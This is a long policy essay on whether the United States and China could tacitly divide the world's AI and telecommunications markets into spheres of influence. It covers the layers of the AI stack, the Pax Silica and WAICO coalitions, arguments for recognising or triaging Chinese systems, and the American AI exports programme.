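# Tacit spheres of technological influence between the United States and China

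## What it would mean to divide the world's AI markets

A technological sphere of influence is a region, or a branch of technology, in which one great power has predominant influence through the systems its companies supply and rival powers limit their challenges to it. The sphere is tacit if the rivals respect it in practice without a stated agreement. A tacit division of artificial intelligence (AI) markets between the United States and China would mean that, without a treaty or an agreed map, Washington tolerated Chinese AI and telecommunications systems in some countries and Beijing tolerated American ones in others.

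Few strategists have specifically proposed that the United States and China divide the world's AI markets. Most writing on spheres of influence concerns armies and alliances. Less of it deals with telecommunications, and very little with AI. But each government has gathered a coalition of states around its own AI plans. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) thought other countries may be running out of time to choose freely between the two.

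### The AI stack

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI, from the power station to the program on a user's phone. The United States and China both have suppliers in every layer.

| Layer | What it provides | An American supplier | A Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and minerals | Electricity, and the metals in chips, magnets and power equipment | MP Materials (rare earths) | China Northern Rare Earth |
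| Chips | The processors that train and run models | Nvidia | Huawei (its Ascend line) |
| Data centres and cloud | Halls of servers, and computing power for rent over the internet | Amazon Web Services | Alibaba Cloud |
| Networks | The base stations, cables and routers that carry data | Cisco (routers and switches) | Huawei (mobile networks) |
| Models | The trained systems that produce text, code or images | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
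| Applications | The programs that people actually use | Microsoft (Copilot) | ByteDance (Doubao) |

Neither country's technology stack is self-sufficient. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. No large American company makes the radio equipment for mobile networks, so a government that turns Huawei down usually buys from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland. An "American stack" therefore means an American and allied one. China's weak layer is chips, because American export controls restrict its access to the best processors and the machinery for making them. The United States and its allies in turn depend on China for minerals, because Chinese refineries process most of the world's rare earths.

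The layers also differ in how much control the seller keeps after the sale, which matters more for influence than the brand's nationality. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes. A maker of base stations can exert pressure more slowly, because the operator needs its spare parts, software updates and engineers for years. A processor already installed in a data centre keeps working whatever its maker's government decides, though the buyer may need a new export licence for the next batch.

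Models can fall at either end of that range. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Leading American developers mostly keep the file on servers they control and sell access over the internet. This lets the developer refuse a customer, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to refuse. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cut foreign nationals off from its newest models, as Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

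With an open-weight model the developer publishes the file. A ministry in Jakarta can download it once, copy it to its own machines and run it without the maker's cloud and without the maker's consent, and no later order from Beijing or Washington can call the copy back. If the machines have no outside connection, the maker does not see what the ministry asks either. American companies publish open-weight models too, but the format has become closely associated with China. The choice before many countries, as ABC News put it, is between America's most advanced chips and AI technologies and China's cheaper open-source systems. ("Open-source" is the looser term, since developers who release the weights often keep back the training data.)

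A ministry that downloads a model still depends on others in some ways. It needs chips and electricity, and it relies on the developer for the next version, which the developer may decide not to publish. The model also keeps any slant from its training, on Taiwan for instance, unless the ministry has the skill to retrain it.

### What makes a sphere

Defense Priorities, an American think tank, uses Andrew Hurrell's definition from *The Concise Oxford Dictionary of Politics*. In a sphere of influence, a predominant outside power seeks to limit the political independence of the weaker states in a particular region and to prevent other outside powers from exercising similar influence there. According to Amitai Etzioni, the dominant power must have more control than the leader of an alliance but less than a colonial ruler. Oliver Stuenkel, in The Ideas Letter's *Spheres of Illusion* (2026), gives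 nearly the same account, and specifies that the dominant power constrains a state's foreign policy and some of its domestic decisions.

By this standard, a large market share alone is not a sphere of influence. Ericsson sells base stations on every continent, but nobody speaks of a Swedish sphere, because Sweden does not use those sales to steer customer countries' foreign policy or keep other powers out. Huawei's sales raise the question only because many in Washington believe that Beijing could and would use them in these ways.

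Great powers may agree on spheres openly, as the victors over Napoleon did in the Concert of Europe and the Allies did at Yalta in 1945. *Spheres by Default*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2026 after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, cites both precedents and warns against letting a Chinese sphere form in Asia. According to the essay, a sphere can also arise by default, when one power accumulates so much influence that others are excluded in practice. This differs slightly from a tacit sphere, in which the rival sees what is happening, could contest it, and decides not to. A sphere can form by default simply because the rival is distracted. The two may look identical from the outside for years, but a government that never decided to hold back has given no sign that it will continue to do so.

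The essay also distinguishes closed spheres from open ones. In a closed sphere, the dominant power limits outside political, economic and military influence, as the Soviet Union did in its bloc. In an open sphere, it has considerable influence but cannot keep other states from operating there. *Spheres by Default* judges a closed Chinese sphere in the Indo-Pacific unlikely, because allies such as Japan and Australia would not go along, and an open one possible before long. Open spheres barely fit Hurrell's definition, under which a power may seek to exclude its rivals and fail, and they do not fit Stuenkel's, which requires the dominant power to actually prevent rivals from gaining comparable influence. People who disagree about "spheres" in AI may therefore be discussing different things, with critics objecting to closed spheres and defenders thinking of open ones.

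*Spheres by Default* distinguishes geographic spheres, which cover a territory, from functional ones, which cover a domain such as telecommunications or cloud computing. In a functional sphere, a state that controls another's digital infrastructure gains influence from its power to restrict access to models, cloud services or networks. It can also use that infrastructure less visibly, for surveillance and censorship. A functional sphere that is open to other powers can become closed to them. The essay raises this concern about Southeast Asia, where Chinese systems would not themselves bar American partnership, but Washington might hesitate to offer its own technology for fear that Beijing would compromise it.

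### A country with three suppliers

If a country uses both American and Chinese technology, it may be hard to say whose sphere it is in. Suppose a country of thirty million people has no AI industry. Huawei built and maintains its mobile networks. Its one large data centre runs on Nvidia processors, which the government bought under an American export licence. The civil service uses those processors to run a Chinese open-weight model that its own engineers downloaded and adapted.

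The better test of whose sphere Sorania falls in is who could hurt it by withdrawing and who is shut out. The products' countries of origin, which would assign two layers to China and one to the United States, are a poor guide.

China has leverage over Sorania's networks. If Huawei stopped sending parts and updates, service would degrade over months, and Sorania's government knows it. Swedish and Finnish firms could still bid for the next contract, so this is at most an open functional sphere, and only if Beijing uses the dependence or Sorania shapes its policy for fear that it might. The United States has leverage over chips because it can refuse to license new processors, although it cannot stop the ones already running. Neither power has much leverage over models. The Chinese developer cannot switch its model off, and if it never publishes another, Sorania can run someone else's open-weight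 model on the same machines.

So Sorania as a territory is in nobody's sphere, though two of its layers lean in opposite directions. Small changes would alter that classification. If the civil service used the same Chinese model through Alibaba Cloud, Beijing could cut off its access and perhaps read its traffic. If Washington made the next chip licence conditional on removing the Huawei network, and Sorania complied, the country would move towards a closed American sphere. If American officials disliked the network but tolerated it and kept licensing the chips, China would have something close to a tacit sphere in Sorania's telecommunications, while the country's computing ran on American hardware.

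### Pax Silica and WAICO

Countries now facing this choice have two organisations to consider. The US State Department coordinates one of them, Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed as the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The non-binding declaration covers the lower part of the stack, which includes minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Members are to depend less on vulnerable supply chains in these areas and invest more in one another's production.

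Helberg counted 22 signatories to the coalition in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By August there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate and looser text on wider access to AI and its infrastructure. Longer membership lists include the European Union, which signed in June, and the Netherlands, which takes part without having signed.

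Commitment within the group is uneven. In November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) described as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories committed to treating the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The ten are the seven founders plus Qatar, the Emirates and India, all of which had joined by February. None of the European and Latin American states that joined in the spring and summer signed.

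Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and global AI governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". In a speech the next day, Xi presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

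Besides China, the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) noted, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In late October the Associated Press still reported 29 founding members.

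Pax Silica concerns who makes and supplies the hardware, while WAICO concerns who sets the rules, so a country could want to join both, as Kazakhstan has. The memberships also don't fit a geographic division, and dividing AI markets by region would mean overruling many governments. Stuenkel quotes one forecast in which the United States gets the Western Hemisphere and the Middle East, and China gets East and Southeast Asia. But Brazil and Venezuela helped to found WAICO, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines have signed up to Pax Silica.

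### What Washington would stop doing

The United States has four main means of contesting a Chinese stack. Accepting such a stack would mostly mean not using some or all of them in a given country or layer.

The cheapest way to contest a Chinese sale is diplomatic pressure, as when American diplomats warn a ministry that it will lose investment or intelligence sharing if it signs a contract with Huawei. A government lender can also subsidise a counter-offer, supplying cheap credit so that an American or allied bid can match the Chinese price. Sanctions restrict the supplier and can also affect its customers. Since 2019 American firms have needed a licence to sell to Huawei, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls.

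The last is exclusion from coalitions. In a statement reported by ABC News, the State Department ruled out trusted partnership in Pax Silica for any country "substantively engaging" with projects built on a rival idea of advanced AI. The department did not specify in the statement how much engagement counts as substantive.

A government could drop these measures one at a time. It might end the threats but keep the cheap loans, so a Chinese supplier would face competition but not coercion. Accepting a Chinese sphere would not oblige American companies to stay out of it, and Microsoft and Nvidia would go on selling there if it were open. The United States would not have to admit Huawei to American networks or concede anything over Taiwan.

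Dividing the world's AI markets is also a separate matter from selling advanced chips to China itself. A president could allow those sales while opposing Huawei throughout Africa, or forbid them without contesting Huawei there. The two policies are still related, since a Chinese firm with better chips has more to export. *Spheres by Default* counts Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to Chinese companies among the concessions that help Beijing build abroad.

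China's side of the bargain is harder to specify. If the United States held back in some countries and China held back nowhere, China would have a sphere of influence, but the two countries would not have divided the market. A tacit arrangement would need some visible restraint from China in return, such as Chinese firms not bidding for the core networks of American allies. Each side would have to infer the other's intentions from which contracts its firms won and which they did not seek.

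## The case for accepting Chinese systems in some regions

Two arguments support tolerating Chinese technology in part of the world. The first, recognition, is that Washington should accept a Chinese sphere because challenging it could lead to war. The second, triage, is that Washington has limited money and diplomatic attention and should not spend them on markets it cannot win or does not need.

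Under recognition, Washington would hold back in places Beijing cared enough about, even where an American bid would succeed. Beijing would also have to respect the line, since one that only a single side observed would do little to prevent war. Triage requires nothing from Beijing. An American lender can pass over a country one year and return the next, and a Chinese firm that wins a contract in between gains a customer without any promise from Washington.

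### Recognition

The best-known advocate of recognition is Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In *The New Spheres of Influence*, Allison (2020) argued that the whole world had become one American sphere after the Cold War, and that officials in Washington mistook this for the end of spheres of influence. America's means of sustaining its sphere had since shrunk. Its share of world output had fallen from nearly half in 1950 to about a seventh. China's economy had grown from 20 per cent of the size of America's in 1991 to 120 per cent, adjusted for local prices. China had the reserves to put $1.3 trillion into its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and the US secretary of state responded by announcing $113 million in new American investment.

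Allison is mainly concerned about war. China and Russia could each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the United States, so even a conventional war with either risks catastrophe. He wants Washington to review how each alliance adds to American security and what risks it brings, then drop some alliances and strengthen others. The United States could still condemn what a rival did in its sphere, impose sanctions and support local resistance, but Allison thinks such measures rarely change a rival's decision when it believes its vital interests are at stake.

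The essay extends spheres of influence "beyond geography". Allison writes that the United States gained an unmatched ability to spy on other countries because Americans led the building of the internet. Since Edward Snowden revealed this, many governments have resisted American pressure not to buy 5G (fifth-generation mobile) equipment from Huawei. Allison's economic advice is to compete harder, and he does not recommend leaving those networks to China. He wants the United States to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it abandoned under Trump, and to combine it with a European one. The combined economies would produce nearly 70 per cent of the world's output, compared with China's 20 per cent.

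O’Rourke and Shifrinson (2022), in *Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence*, explain in more detail how a sphere might prevent a war. They do not advocate spheres. Their complaint is that American strategists see the costs and overlook the benefits, of which they describe five:

- A sphere puts a buffer of other states between two great powers. An attacker would have to get through it first, so neither side need treat every troop movement as an emergency.
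- Once both sides know where a sphere lies, each knows what the other will fight for. They are less likely to start a crisis by guessing wrong.
- The leading power restrains the smaller states in its sphere from fighting one another, which leaves fewer local wars for outsiders to join.
- Running a sphere satisfies some of a great power's ambition and uses up its money and attention, so it has less reason to venture further away.
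- Great powers can trade changes in their spheres for concessions on other matters. With China, these could include trade and arms control.

These spheres can be tacit and need not be closed. O'Rourke and Shifrinson expect the leading power to tolerate a rival's trade and cultural activity inside its sphere, but to object when the rival acts in ways that would significantly affect the smaller states' foreign policy. By that account, American cloud companies could operate in a Chinese sphere, and Huawei in an American one, until one side decided that a rival's data centre would significantly affect foreign policy.

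Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, accepts their reasoning. In Responsible Statecraft's *US-China symposium* in January 2026, he proposed putting Taiwan in the Chinese sphere and Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines in the American one. The United States would yield to Beijing over disputed rocks and reefs and concentrate on defending its allies' home islands. Brown University's *Reconceptualizing Spheres of Influence with China* summarises his 2026 article for *The Washington Quarterly*, in which he defends mutual recognition of geographic spheres as a path to stability over Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea.

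Beijing may not want such an arrangement. Chinese officials and scholars associate the term "sphere of influence" with the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers carved out zones of control in China, and Goldstein suggests that diplomats speak of "new type great power relations" instead. Zhou (2020) replied to Allison in *A stronger China has no reason to seek a sphere of influence* that China did not need one. A different term might remove the embarrassment, but it would not help if the two governments disagreed about the size of the sphere. Sarang Shidore of the Quincy Institute, another contributor to the Responsible Statecraft symposium, expects Beijing to want pre-eminence in Southeast Asia and South Asia, far beyond the coastal waters that Goldstein would yield.

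Even critics of spheres of influence take the aim of preventing great-power war seriously. The Quincy Institute's *Spheres of Influence Are Not the Answer* (2025) counts such a war among the existential threats to humanity and accepts that anything that dramatically reduced the chance of a world war would be welcome, but argues that spheres would not have that effect.

### From territory to technology

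Allison, O'Rourke and Shifrinson, and Goldstein write mainly about territory, alliances and armed forces. Some of their reasoning fails when applied to a cloud contract.

A belt of countries with Huawei equipment does not slow a cyberattack the way distance slows an army, because a hacker can reach an American computer from almost any network in the world. American troops stationed in those countries would be in closer contact with Chinese systems, because their calls and data might travel over them. Keeping Chinese equipment out of America's own networks gives some protection, but Washington can do that without conceding anything abroad.

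Clear boundaries between spheres of influence carry over better to technology, at least in the lower layers of the technology stack. Anyone can see who won the contract for a national mobile network or who built a data centre. Governments can also count chips and stop them at a border, according to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), but they cannot do this with model capabilities, which spread through open weights and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If Washington and Beijing each promised to keep their models out of certain countries, neither could tell whether an engineer in one of those countries had downloaded a model anyway.

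*Spheres of influence in a multipolar world* (Latham, 2022) lists five features that have made spheres less prone to war. Latham means geographic spheres, but his list is a useful test for technology too. The table applies it to Chinese systems in a country like Sorania, the imaginary buyer with a Huawei network, American chips and a Chinese open-weight model.

| Feature of a stable sphere | Mobile networks | Cloud services | Open-weight models |
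|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone understands its boundaries | Mostly: a network covers one country | Partly: a data centre can serve customers in neighbouring countries | No: anyone can download the file |
| The leading power can steer the weaker state and keep rivals out | Partly: the state needs parts and updates, but rivals can bid next time | Partly: the provider can cut off service, but the customer can rent elsewhere | No: the developer cannot recall a copy |
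| The weaker state accepts its position | Varies by country | Varies by country | Hardly applies: the user depends little on the developer |
| It does not overlap with a rival's sphere | Partly: operators can mix suppliers | No: customers can use several providers at once | No: one machine can run models from both countries |
| Other great powers recognise it | No: Washington campaigns against Huawei | No | No |

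By this test, China could have a fairly stable sphere in mobile networks if Washington stopped resisting it. A Chinese sphere in cloud services would be looser, and one in open-weight models could hardly exist. But instability is much less dangerous here than in Latham's cases, because it leads a ministry to change its cloud supplier, for example, whereas instability in a territorial sphere may lead to war.

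For the same reason, recognition offers less in technology. O'Rourke and Shifrinson think a war between the United States and China would most likely begin with a miscalculation over Taiwan or a maritime dispute in the South or East China Sea. Competition for a cloud contract in Brazil seems very unlikely to start a war, so ending it would barely reduce the risk. American tolerance might still improve relations and so make a crisis over Taiwan easier to manage, but that is a much weaker claim than O'Rourke and Shifrinson's argument about buffers and red lines.

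The effect on ambition may even be the opposite of the one claimed. A territorial sphere can tie down a rival because policing it costs money, whereas exporting technology can make money. In *The Other AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) expect revenue and data from Chinese systems abroad to flow back to Chinese firms and support further growth. Bad loans would offset some of the gain, since Chinese banks have often lent to borrowers who were unlikely to repay. The argument about small states is also weak, because a company that maintains two neighbours' phone networks has little power to stop them from fighting each other.

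Of the arguments for spheres of influence, the one about bargaining applies best to technology. The United States could give up its threats, sanctions and subsidised counter-offers country by country in return for something it wanted more, such as the joint effort against the spread of dangerous AI that Sebastian Mallaby has proposed. But Washington could promise Beijing only its own restraint, because it could not guarantee that a country such as Indonesia would buy from Huawei.

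A territorial settlement over Taiwan would matter more to AI than one anywhere else, because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has its main factories there. A settlement that left Taiwan in China's sphere could give Beijing influence over the chips the American stack runs on. Goldstein says that the United States has no vital interests at stake in the island's future, and his symposium statement does not mention the chips. A defender of his position could reply that a war over Taiwan would probably stop the factories anyway. The choice would then be between some Chinese influence over the chip supply and some risk of losing it altogether, and it would depend on how likely a war seems without a settlement.

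### Triage in 5G

The argument from triage appeared in American debates over 5G several years before it reached AI. *The 5G Ecosystem* (Medin and Louie 2019), a study for the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that banning Chinese equipment at home would not stop its spread abroad. Most countries were building 5G on radio frequencies below 6 gigahertz. In the United States, federal agencies, above all the military, occupied much of that range, so American carriers were turning to far higher frequencies, which have a shorter range and require many more base stations. Manufacturers had little reason to build equipment for a system that few other countries wanted. Huawei's revenue had already risen from about $28 billion in 2009 to $107 billion in 2018, while Ericsson's and Nokia's had fallen. If Chinese suppliers kept gaining customers elsewhere, the companies still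 serving America would have less to spend on research.

Inside Quantum Technology's *Defense Innovation Board Advocates ‘Zero-Trust’ Network Model with QKD* reported that the board therefore advised the Pentagon to prepare for a "post-Western" wireless ecosystem, assume that all network infrastructure will eventually be open to attack, and adopt a "zero-trust" design. In such a design, being on a particular network gives a computer no special access. Each user and device must prove its identity for each request, and encryption protects the data in transit. An American officer abroad could then send a report through a Huawei base station without Huawei being able to read it. The operator could still block the message or record who was communicating and when.

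The study gave advice on living with Chinese networks but did not name any country to leave to Huawei. It also proposed that the Pentagon share its lower frequencies with commercial carriers, which would help American industry compete.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race* later examined every country's official policy and found outright bans on Huawei in eight countries besides the United States, almost all of them close US allies. Others, such as Vietnam and France, had avoided or phased out its equipment more quietly. But the threat of losing American intelligence sharing meant little to countries that were not close security partners, and Washington had no American supplier to offer in Huawei's place. The Council's task force wanted American lenders to help finance Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, and Washington to plan for a future in which China controls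 much of the world's 5G infrastructure.

*Meeting the China Challenge* (2020), from the UC San Diego 21st Century China Center, came closer to accepting Huawei as a matter of policy. A 28-member working group chaired by Peter Cowhey, under a task force led by Susan Shirk and Orville Schell, wrote it for whoever would take office as president in 2021. According to its main conclusions on 5G, as quoted by Asia Times, some countries, especially American allies, could feasibly ban Huawei, but it could not be excluded from the whole world because Chinese components, phones and software would be mixed in among billions of connected users. The report recommended that the United States reduce the dangers of espionage and sabotage in several layers, including the applications and devices that people use on the network.

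The group warned that letting the global technology system split into "hostile camps" would be self-defeating and impracticable. It tolerated Huawei abroad to keep the system together, not to divide the world into spheres of influence.

The Asia Times columnist who wrote about the report took the argument further. He argued that if the United States was not prepared to build a national champion in telecommunications equipment, it should leave that field to China, buy the cheaper Chinese equipment for its own networks, and concentrate on the applications that run on them, where the profits are. This would divide the technology by layer, with China supplying the base stations and the United States the software. He added that he would rather not cede 5G at all.

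The board's remedy is harder to apply to AI. A mobile network only has to carry data, so encryption can hide the content from the company that runs it. A cloud provider normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, although special hardware can limit what the provider sees. Encryption also doesn't change the answers a model gives. A government that used a Chinese model to screen visa applications could protect the traffic perfectly and still receive slanted advice. Accepting Huawei's networks with enough encryption is therefore no reason to accept Chinese clouds and models.

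### Triage in AI

Lu and Winter-Levy offer the most developed version of this case for AI, although they want to help the United States compete. They argue that Washington lacks the public money to match China everywhere and that the political drawbacks of raising it would outweigh the benefits. In 2024 the US Export-Import Bank authorised $8.4 billion of support, compared with $117.5 billion from the World Bank. The Export-Import Bank's programme for competing with Chinese exporters covers ten sectors, but between 2020 and 2023 it put 88 per cent of its support into renewable energy and wireless communications. AI and seven other sectors shared the remaining 12 per cent.

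They would concentrate on the cloud and model layers in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. These countries have regional influence and growing demand for AI, and their data centres could also serve their neighbours. One argument for the cloud layer was that America already led in it. In mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 59 per cent of the world's capacity in hyperscale (very large) data centres, and China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself. Another argument was that Washington could restrict the service later.

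In return, Washington would ask for limited commitments, such as enforcing export controls, securing data centres and removing Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems, but would not ask a country to cut all its technology ties with China. Lu and Winter-Levy warn that if the United States refuses to accept any Chinese technology in its target countries, it may have to settle for smaller partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay. They add that ceding major markets is unlikely to be the right approach.

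Lu and Winter-Levy therefore mostly propose tolerating Chinese systems for some functions within a country. Huawei might keep much of Indonesia's phone network while an American company ran the government's cloud, giving each power an open functional sphere in the same country. Countries outside the five would get less public money, but Lu and Winter-Levy do not suggest leaving them to China. They do not ration open-weight models by country, which would make little sense because a single release reaches every market at once. Whenever a Chinese developer releases such a model, they want American companies to publish one at least as good.

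American money is best spent in the markets where it would most change the outcome, and these may not be the markets where America is strongest. Suppose a lender has enough cheap credit for one of three equally valuable markets. The loan would raise an American supplier's chance of winning from 80 to 85 per cent in the first market, from 30 to 60 per cent in the second, and from 5 to 10 per cent in the third. The lender should choose the second, where the loan adds 30 percentage points rather than five.

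By that standard, part of Lu and Winter-Levy's reasoning is open to doubt. They favour these countries partly because the big American cloud companies are already likely to invest there, so a little public money could attract a lot of private investment. But companies that are likely to invest anyway may not need the help. Public money would probably do more in Nigeria, which had more than 19,000 technology start-ups in mid-2025 but no full-scale data centre built by any of the big American cloud companies.

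### Where the two arguments part

Recognition and triage would lead Washington to hold back in different places. Recognition depends on how much Beijing cares about a region, so Washington would hold back in China's neighbourhood. Purely as an illustration, O'Rourke and Shifrinson sketch a Chinese sphere that includes much of the island chain off China's coast and places such as North Korea and Myanmar. If Shidore is right that Beijing would want all of Southeast Asia, recognition might mean yielding in Indonesia, one of the five markets where Lu and Winter-Levy most want Washington to compete.

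The opposite problem arises in South America, which a division into regional spheres would presumably assign to the United States. Karthik Sankaran of the Quincy Institute points out in the Responsible Statecraft symposium that China is the largest trading partner of much of the continent and can build electricity systems there on a scale that the United States cannot match. An American official defending a sphere would have to oppose those Chinese projects, while one practising triage might leave them alone. The argument from recognition offers very little guidance on Kenya and Nigeria.

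Latham suggests a way to combine the two. In his view, Washington should oppose a rival's sphere if it would shut the United States out of a key region economically, shift the balance of power in an important one, weaken America's own sphere or threaten the American homeland. He also considers whether resistance can work, which depends on the local balance of power, which side cares more, and whether the smaller states are willing and able to resist. Sorania's Huawei network would probably not justify opposition, since American companies could still sell there. A Chinese cloud monopoly across Southeast Asia might, and resistance would be more likely to succeed if governments in the region wanted a second supplier.

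Proposals to apply either argument to the whole AI stack are very hard to find. The phrase itself is in use, as in Weber's *Making Sense of Technological Spheres of Influence*, but *Spheres by Default* applies the idea to technology only as a warning. According to Kritik Bakis' *The Tragedy of Great-Power Foreign Policy*, Emma Ashford would accept other powers' spheres but keep economic tools to counter aggression, so she need not give up markets in those spheres. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that governments will readily trade sovereignty for American technology. That criticism is a reason to expect less from contesting every market, but it is not a proposal to stop.

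Paul Heer of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs told Responsible Statecraft that the United States and China already have overlapping spheres in Asia, especially in economics and diplomacy, and that American acceptance of the overlap could avert a conflict. A country with both Chinese networks and American cloud services would fit that description well, though Heer did not mention AI.

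## The case for contesting every market

Official American policy is close to the opposite of both recognition and triage. In America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House pledged to export the full American stack, from chips to applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". It argued that failing to meet foreign demand would be an unforced error, because buyers would turn to America's rivals. President Trump signed an executive order the same day to set up the American AI Exports Program to organise these exports.

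Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, treats market share as part of the AI race, alongside innovation and supply chains. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, he said that American-led systems must be "the global default". But a default can have exceptions, as Windows was the default on office computers while some people used Macs, so anyone who wants to contest every market has to explain why the exceptions would matter.

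### From market share to power

One argument for contesting every market is that sales pay for research. Training a new model costs roughly the same whether ten million people use it or a hundred million. Suppose the next model costs $6 billion to develop, and every million paying users bring in $100 million a year after the cost of serving them. A developer with 60 million users can cover that with one year's income. If another 20 million paying users in new markets choose it over a Chinese rival, it has $2 billion more a year to spend on the model after that, and the rival has $2 billion less.

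The research argument is much stronger for rich or very large markets than for small, poor ones. If users in a poor country bring in a tenth as much, or $10 each, 20 million of them are worth $200 million, and a government that subsidised the sale could easily spend more than the company gained. A Chinese developer also earns nothing directly when a ministry downloads an open-weight model. The money comes from cloud services and hardware, so the argument supports competing for a cloud contract in India but gives little reason to counter a free download in Laos.

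Software developers make small markets more important. Programmers prefer to write for a platform that many people already use, and their programs then attract more users. Nvidia benefits from this through CUDA, the software programmers use to write for its processors. Code written for CUDA usually needs reworking before it will run on Huawei's Ascend chips. If Ascend became the usual chip in a dozen countries, programmers there would learn Huawei's software, find its faults and publish tools for it, and a good tool written in Nairobi would help Huawei's customers everywhere. Models are easier to swap than chips, and how far such habits tie a country to a supplier has to be judged from the evidence on dependence.

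Technical standards tend to follow use as well. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) point out in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese rules already determine what data a developer may train on, what a model may generate and which reviews it must pass before release. If another government copied those rules, Chinese companies would already comply, while American ones would have to change their products. Wong and Fedasiuk fear that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards even while American models remain more capable. They want Washington to take part in the international bodies that write the rules, which it has been reluctant to do.

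Voting in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, is a real reason to care about every country, because each member state has one vote and Laos counts for as much as India. But buying an American cloud service does not commit a government's vote, and sending a diplomat to the meetings may achieve more than subsidising a sale.

Finally, a supplier can use a customer's dependence against it. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai write that each layer of the Chinese technology stack a country adopts makes it harder to leave. In Indonesia, for example, Huawei dominates 5G networks, and Alibaba and JD.com have invested heavily in the largest e-commerce platforms. Cronin and Lai expect Beijing to add AI services and rules on top of these, and to gain lasting political leverage.

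Helberg makes the same point when he calls dependency a leash. Welcoming India to Pax Silica in February 2026, he said that signing meant refusing "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. An Indonesian minister who remembered the June order against Anthropic could accept his argument and conclude that Indonesia should avoid depending on the United States too.

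Cronin and Lai try to resolve this difficulty by arguing that Washington should give countries "a meaningful choice" and help them build their own AI capacity. They complain that American initiatives such as Pax Silica mostly strengthen supply, and they propose a fund to help foreign partners pay for AI infrastructure. This is a more attractive offer than dependence on America, but it is hard to combine with Helberg's global default, because some governments will choose Chinese systems if the choice is real.

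### The exports programme

The executive order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble complete export packages. Each package had to include hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications, and each group had to name the countries or regions it wanted to sell to. Federal agencies could support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and insurance. The program was meant to match Chinese suppliers, which often sell a network, a data centre and the credit to pay for them in one deal.

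The government has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI, and the Commerce Department is setting up a National SI Center as the main gateway for exporters, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). American companies were keen to take part, and by July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff for this kind of commercial diplomacy.

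On 16 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments and customers from a "menu". Listed packages get faster export-control reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal finance. Salesforce, for instance, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use its own models as well as other companies'.

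By late 2026, the programme had delivered only a list of approved sellers. The diplomats still had to take the list to buyers, and a place on it does not guarantee federal money, because a government notice makes any export assistance conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026).

It will also be hard to tell whether the programme changes anything. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use it as a foreign policy tool rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If the company wins another contract in one of them, Commerce can count that as a success even though China may have lost nothing.

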